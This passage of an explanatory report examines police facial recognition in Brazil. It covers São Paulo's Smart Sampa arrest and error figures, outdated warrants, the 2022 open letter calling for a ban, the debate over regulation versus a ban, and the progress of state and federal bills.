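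According to São Paulo's own numbers, about 91 percent of Smart Sampa stops ended in an arrest. This also differs sharply from the 2025 survey by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office, which Rodrigues quotes as claiming that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil resulted in mistaken identification. Rodrigues gives neither the period nor the number of stops behind the claim. It may be true of some early or small deployments, but it is not true of Smart Sampa on the city's numbers.

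### When the software finds the right person

Outdated warrants are a bigger problem in São Paulo than false matches. In 141 cases over the year, the cameras had apparently identified the right person, but the warrant was no longer valid. A court might have acquitted them or ordered their release without anyone updating the national warrant database. Half of these warrants concerned unpaid child support or other family maintenance. Brazilian courts can jail people to make them pay such debts, and a warrant should lapse once they have paid.

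*Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026), a newspaper column, retells one such case from an investigation by the news outlet Núcleo Jornalismo. Guards arrested a man at a public health clinic on a 2018 warrant, although he was already serving his sentence under an open regime, which allows a prisoner to work outside. The city posted a video of the arrest on its YouTube channel. A judge noticed the mistake at a hearing the next day. The man was applying for a job as a driver, and colleagues saw the video. A court later awarded him R$5,000, treating the public exposure as serious but giving less weight to his time in custody.

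The state's lawyers blamed the warrant database, which the National Council of Justice runs. Better face matching would not have helped this man. An ordinary identity check could have led to the same arrest, but cameras search for everyone in the database at once, so they find many more of the people who should no longer be in it.

His case also shows a gap in the city's statistics, which list people as released only if the police let them go at the station. Someone freed by a judge the next day would presumably be counted as a successful arrest, so the figure of 141 may be too low.

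Other complaints concern arrests in which both the match and the warrant were correct. Nunes objected in 2019 that police were using the technology to jail petty drug dealers, when people had expected it to focus on murder and other serious crimes. Drug trafficking and robbery each accounted for 24 percent of the arrests in the Rede's survey. In São Paulo's second report, 38 of the 1,198 people arrested were wanted for homicide, 113 for robbery and 98 for drug trafficking. Half fall under "other", which includes traffic offences, illegal weapons and maintenance debts. Error rates don't measure whether these arrests are harmful, which is a question of criminal policy.

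### Do the arrests reduce crime?

The authorities' main argument is the number of fugitives they have caught. Minas Gerais counts over 2,500 arrests since 2025. São Paulo had passed 3,500 by September 2026, according to Miguel, and displays its results on an LED panel in the city centre called the Prisômetro, or "prison meter". Jornal Pequeno's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender 105 pessoas no Maranhão em 2026* (2026) reports 105 arrests in the first ten months of 2026 in Maranhão, which has a smaller programme.

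These totals have grown far beyond what researchers could track through press reports. CESeC identified 509 arrests nationwide between 2019 and 2022, and Nunes said at the time that the real number was much higher. The police can reasonably argue that the cameras find wanted people, including some wanted for murder and rape, but it is unknown how many of them the police would have caught anyway.

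Ferreira and colleagues, the Rio police officers, found that police capture fugitives at a rate 309 times higher with facial recognition than with traditional stops. The comparison favours the cameras because officers in an ordinary stop usually don't know whether the person is wanted, while an alert sends them after someone who probably is. The ratio also leaves out any harm to the people whose faces the cameras scanned. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the technology, the databases and the way police respond to alerts still need adjustment.

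More arrests don't necessarily mean less crime, because a fugitive may have committed no offence for years and someone who owes maintenance may be no danger to the public. To measure the effect on crime, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the cameras. Nunes presented a study of Smart Sampa that used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime where a policy is in force with the change over the same period in similar places without it. The study found no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators. This is evidence against the city's promise of greater safety, but it doesn't prove that the cameras have no effect. A small effect can be hard to distinguish from normal variation in crime, and Nunes's slides give no margin of error.

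Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from information that police do not disclose. In the 2024 study of 50 projects that CESeC carried out with LAPIN, a Brazilian research group on internet policy, many agencies did not even name their supplier. Calculating an error rate would require the number of faces scanned, alerts raised, and alerts that analysts rejected, as well as the result of every stop. To find out how many wanted people the software misses, police would have to test it with volunteers whose faces they had added to the watchlist.

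São Paulo publishes more than most, but its reports cover only what happens from the stop onward, so they leave out alerts that operators dismissed. They also take a person's colour from the warrant, so in a false match they presumably record the colour of the wanted person, not of the person the guards stopped. Even complete records of this kind would not show whether the system misidentifies Black people more often. The arrest counter on the city government's website has no field for errors, and in October 2026 the site still listed only the two reports, the second of which ends in November 2025.

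## Why does Lavits back a ban, and how far has the campaign got?

In 2022 Lavits and MediaLab.UFRJ were among several dozen signatories of an open letter asking for a total ban on facial recognition in public security. The letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022), is dated March 8. It contains much of the reasoning that Bruno and Firmino later summarized under six headings in Kyoto. On June 20 the coalition's executive secretary emailed it to a commission of jurists preparing an AI bill for the Senate, with a copy to the ANPD.

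### The open letter

The signatories' main argument is that constant, massive and indiscriminate surveillance violates people's rights "in itself", even if someone could build a system that made no errors. Passers-by cannot refuse the check, and the police have no reason to suspect most of them. The signatories say this treats everyone as guilty and undermines the presumption of innocence.

More accurate software would not answer this objection, and the signatories think it could make matters worse. A system trained to recognise Black or trans people more reliably also makes them easier to map and follow, and a government could use it to persecute them. The signatories therefore call for a ban rather than a moratorium, which would suspend the technology only until something changed, such as its error rate or the law. They believe no such change would be enough. Even a proven benefit to public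 safety would not, in their view, justify restricting the privacy of everyone who uses a street.

They make five demands:

1. Governments at every level should prohibit facial recognition in public security, including systems that private companies run for them.
2. Governments should stop all existing projects and make plans so that people whose rights the systems violated can seek reparation.
3. Governments should publish impact reports on each project, with its cost, the stops and arrests it led to, and its rates of false positives and false negatives. The ANPD should require these reports where necessary.
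4. Companies should not supply the technology for policing, and banks and development agencies should not pay for it.
5. Public defenders, prosecutors and the ANPD should work for a ban, if necessary by taking governments to court.

The second demand suggests that "reparations" in the Kyoto talk meant compensation. The third would produce most of the figures researchers now lack, and a government could meet it without banning anything. The fourth covers donations as well as sales. The signatories cite a survey by Al Sur, a group of Latin American digital rights organisations, which found that companies had donated a significant share of the technology in use in Brazil.

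The ban's scope is less clear. The letter's main argument concerns cameras that scan everyone, but the signatories also object to officers using facial recognition on their phones during stops. They mention in a footnote that legal scholars distinguish public security from criminal prosecution, but they do not say whether detectives could still compare one image from a robbery with a police database. Such a search involves far fewer people than a live camera, so the argument about mass surveillance applies only weakly.

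### Bias and oppression

Souza and Zanatta (2021), in *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil*, separate two objections that campaigners often make together. The first, which they call "endemic bias", is that the technology is too inaccurate, above all for people who are not white, and that its errors do serious damage in racially unequal societies. The natural remedy for this is to pause its use until it improves. They take the second, "endemic oppression", from the American scholars Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog, who argue that even a flawless system harms civil liberties because people behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. The two scholars compare facial recognition to landmines, which many countries chose to prohibit rather than regulate.

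When Souza and Zanatta wrote, Brazilian groups were still mainly making the first argument. Coalizão Direitos na Rede had published letters in 2019 and 2020 that raised concerns about police use and pointed towards regulation. Souza and Zanatta thought the debate might move on to a ban, as it did in the 2022 letter.

The letter still uses some evidence of the first kind. The signatories mention a British police system that, up to 2018, was wrong in 98 percent of its matches to fugitives. That is a strong reason to stop using that system, but a defender could reply that newer ones are better. The signatories also cite a 2021 UN Human Rights Council resolution that warned about facial recognition without proper safeguards, which supports regulation at least as well as a ban.

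*Por um reconhecimento facial antidiscriminatório* (Nóbrega and Zaidan, 2023), published in the journal of the National Council of Justice, takes the opposite approach to bias, calling it imperative to assemble diverse face databases and combat racial bias in the systems. This is sensible if bias in the systems is the whole problem, but it does not correct a biased list of warrants, and the letter's signatories consider a larger collection of Black faces a further danger.

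### Could strict regulation be enough?

Some of the groups that signed the letter, including CESeC, have also recommended rules for using the technology. Rodrigues reports that CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office, in their 2025 survey, recommended regular independent audits, time limits on storing biometric data, more openness about contracts and databases, and tighter control of private operators. They also proposed requiring police to get a judge's authorisation before using facial recognition results in an investigation. CESeC may see such limits as the best available protection while Congress is unwilling to pass a ban. INCLO has drawn up principles for police use that include impact assessments and judicial authorisation, and Ramiro and Cruz offer principles for cities.

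Judicial authorisation works best for recorded footage. A judge can allow police to search for one suspect in the images from one bus on one evening. With a live camera, a judge may have good reason to look for a particular fugitive, but that doesn't justify checking the thousands of other people who walk past. A strict law could still narrow the search, for example by allowing cameras at one station for one day to find a kidnapper and requiring the software to delete every face that does not match. Such a law would not allow a permanent system like Rio's.

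Whether that would be acceptable depends on how much a brief, automatic check harms someone the software never flags. A supporter of regulation can argue that the harm is very small. The signatories' best reply is that the cameras stay in place afterwards, and only a rule prevents the next government from storing the faces or adding names to the watchlist. Brazil's experience partly supports this reply, since the justice ministry's 2025 ordinance already exempts the police's main use of live cameras.

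A ban is easier to enforce than a rule with exceptions, because any facial recognition camera in use would break it, whereas an exception requires someone to examine each search. A police force that conceals its cameras from researchers might still ignore a ban. Under a ban, police could not use the technology even to find a missing child or an armed fugitive. The letter makes no exception for such cases and describes the technology's benefits as isolated and questionable.

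Public demand for security is a harder problem for the campaign. The Kyoto session report on the IGF page concedes that the cameras satisfy "demands for safety fed by the fear of urban violence". Souza and Zanatta named the sense of a public security crisis as one of two main obstacles to a ban. A right still holds even if most people would give it up, but a ban needs the votes of legislators who want to be re-elected.

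The campaign may persuade voters more easily by talking about money. In slides for the Câmara dos Deputados in September 2025, Nunes pointed out that some cities in Bahia received facial recognition although fewer than 5 percent of their homes had sanitation. In Goiás the technology went to cities where 20 to 50 percent of public school students had no internet access. If the money came from a fund reserved for security, though, a mayor could not necessarily have spent it on sewers.

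### The campaign and the state and city bills

Coalizão Direitos na Rede launched the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take My Face Out of Your Sights") in June 2022 at the Fórum Internet Brasil, according to IHU (2023). The coalition has about 60 member organisations. Horrara Moreira, the lawyer who wrote the campaign's guide for jurists, coordinated the campaign. In 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, gave the campaign an award.

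A companion initiative, #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get Out of My Face"), took the demand to state assemblies and city councils. On June 21, 2022, the day after the coalition emailed its letter to the Senate, 50 legislators from several parties, across 12 states and the Federal District, introduced bills to ban facial recognition in public spaces. The São Paulo bill, PL 385/2022, would forbid public authorities to obtain, buy, receive, develop or use the technology, among other things. The ban on receiving it would cover donated systems.

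Brasil de Fato reported that the initiative's organisers were Coding Rights, MediaLab.UFRJ, Lavits, the consumer institute Idec and CESeC. MediaLab.UFRJ helped write the model bill that legislators adapted, but Lavits as a network apparently did not, since Nunes did not name it among the groups that had. Coding Rights' *Legislators from all regions of Brazil present bills to ban facial recognition* quotes Débora Pio, who belongs to both MediaLab.UFRJ and Lavits, as saying that mass surveillance increases the vulnerability of people whom basic public services already fail to reach.

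No state appears to have enacted the ban. In Recife, the councillors Portela and Moraes proposed a city law restricting the use of the technology to identify people, verify them or sort them into categories. The city also had its own campaign, Sem Câmera na Minha Cara ("No Camera in My Face"). In Rio Grande do Sul, the national campaign, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, publicly supported a committee's opinion on another bill in its *Nota de apoio ao parecer da CCJ PL 16 2023 ALRS* (2023).

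A state or city ban might also face a legal challenge. The second obstacle Souza and Zanatta identified was Brazil's federal system, which concentrates power over privacy legislation at the national level. A constitutional amendment in February 2022 increased that concentration by giving the federal government exclusive power to legislate on personal data protection. Supporters of the bills can answer that a state may decide what equipment its own police buy. That is plausible for state police, but a state law could not stop the federal police from using the technology.

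The bills have probably influenced public debate more than the law. *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, a study of the three campaigns based on documents and interviews, concludes that they helped broaden discussion of facial recognition. It describes their move offline, through partnerships with local groups, as both a challenge and a way to reach new audiences. The workshops at Criptofunk in Maré were one example.

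Lavits itself played a fairly small part. It signed the letter, helped to organise #SaiDaMinhaCara, posted news of the bills and the campaign on its website, and presented in Kyoto what it called an "advocacy project" for a ban. Its members did more through their laboratories. The coalition ran the national campaign and dealt with the Senate.

### ViaQuatro and Smart Sampa

According to a post on Lavits's website, the São Paulo court of justice upheld a ban on data collection by ViaQuatro, the company that runs line 4 of the city's metro. ViaQuatro had used cameras to analyse how passengers reacted to advertisements, and a court ordered it to pay R$100,000 for capturing their images for commercial purposes without consent. Campaigners often mention this case alongside police cameras, although ViaQuatro was not looking for wanted people. The ruling shows that a court will protect passengers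 from a company that films their faces to sell advertising, but it does not settle what the police may do, especially as Brazil's data protection law exempts public security.

The dispute over Smart Sampa did concern policing. The first version of the tender, which the city published in late 2022, included skin colour among the characteristics operators could search by and *vadiagem*, or loitering, among the behaviours the system should detect. *Vadiagem* is a minor offence under a 1941 law, and police have historically used it against poor and Black people. Together, the two functions would have let the city search for a type of person instead of a particular suspect, without matching a face to a warrant. Jararaca, Firmino's laboratory in Curitiba, published an article titled *Smart Sampa e o reconhecimento racial*, which changes "facial recognition" to "racial recognition".

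The city suspended the tender after the protests, removed the two terms and went ahead. Critics had won a real change to the contract, but the amended system still compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and it has since become one of the largest in the country. In Souza and Zanatta's terms, the city answered the objection to bias, at least on paper, but not the objection to oppression.

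### The federal AI bill

The commission that received the open letter finished its draft in December 2022, and the president of the Senate introduced it in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023, a general AI bill. For public security, the draft allowed continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if a separate federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in an individual criminal case. It also limited such use to serious crimes, crimes in progress and the search for victims or missing people. Congress had passed no such law, so the draft amounted to a moratorium, which the letter's signatories had rejected as too weak.

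The Senate then weakened this protection. In May 2024 the campaign, the coalition and four other groups sent comments on a revised text to its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes (Coalizão Direitos na Rede et al., 2024). That July the coalition urged Congress to pass the bill but add a ban on police use (Biometric Update, *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*). After senators proposed almost 200 amendments, the Senate approved the bill on December 10, 2024, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024).

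The approved text prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, but with nearly the same exceptions as the justice ministry's later ordinance, including the one for arrest warrants. It also drops the requirement for a separate federal law. The Senate's ban would therefore permit most of what Brazilian police now do with live cameras, though unlike the ordinance it would also bind states and cities that pay for their own systems.

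Between May and September 2025 a special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings on the bill, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has summarised. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, then proposed loosening the rules for facial recognition in public spaces. In December the coalition's members and the campaign protested, calling the plan unconstitutional and asking for regulatory mechanisms (Transparência Brasil, *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, 2025). The campaign had set out to win a total ban and was now trying to stop the Chamber from weakening a text that already had broad exceptions. Its aim may not have changed, since a group that wants a ban can still oppose a worse law.

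The bill has since stalled. On June 9, 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished the report. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate, which must consider the bill again if the Chamber changes it. In July, Congress put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). There have been no reports of a vote since, so as of December 2026 the bill still appears to be before the Chamber.

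A narrower bill, PL 1828/2023, has moved faster. It sets rules for facial recognition by public bodies and essential public services. Its sponsor, Rodrigo Gambale, had earlier proposed a São Paulo state law to put the technology in metro and train stations. In LAPIN's *Nota técnica PL 865 2019* (2021), digital rights groups asked the governor to veto it. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) describes PL 1828/2023 shortly before the Chamber was due to consider it in July. That version permitted facial recognition cameras in streets, public buildings, stations and train carriages. Police would need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority to search for a missing person, and the search would have a time limit.

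The same text prohibited "mass surveillance". The signatories of the 2022 letter would say that any street camera that scans all passers-by is mass surveillance, so the prohibition's effect would depend on how the law or the courts define the term. The bill has since moved from the Chamber to the Senate, and Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023) lists it as awaiting its next procedural step on September 1, 2026. If the Senate passes it with those permissions intact, Brazil's first national law on police facial recognition will authorise the street cameras that Lavits and the coalition want to ban.
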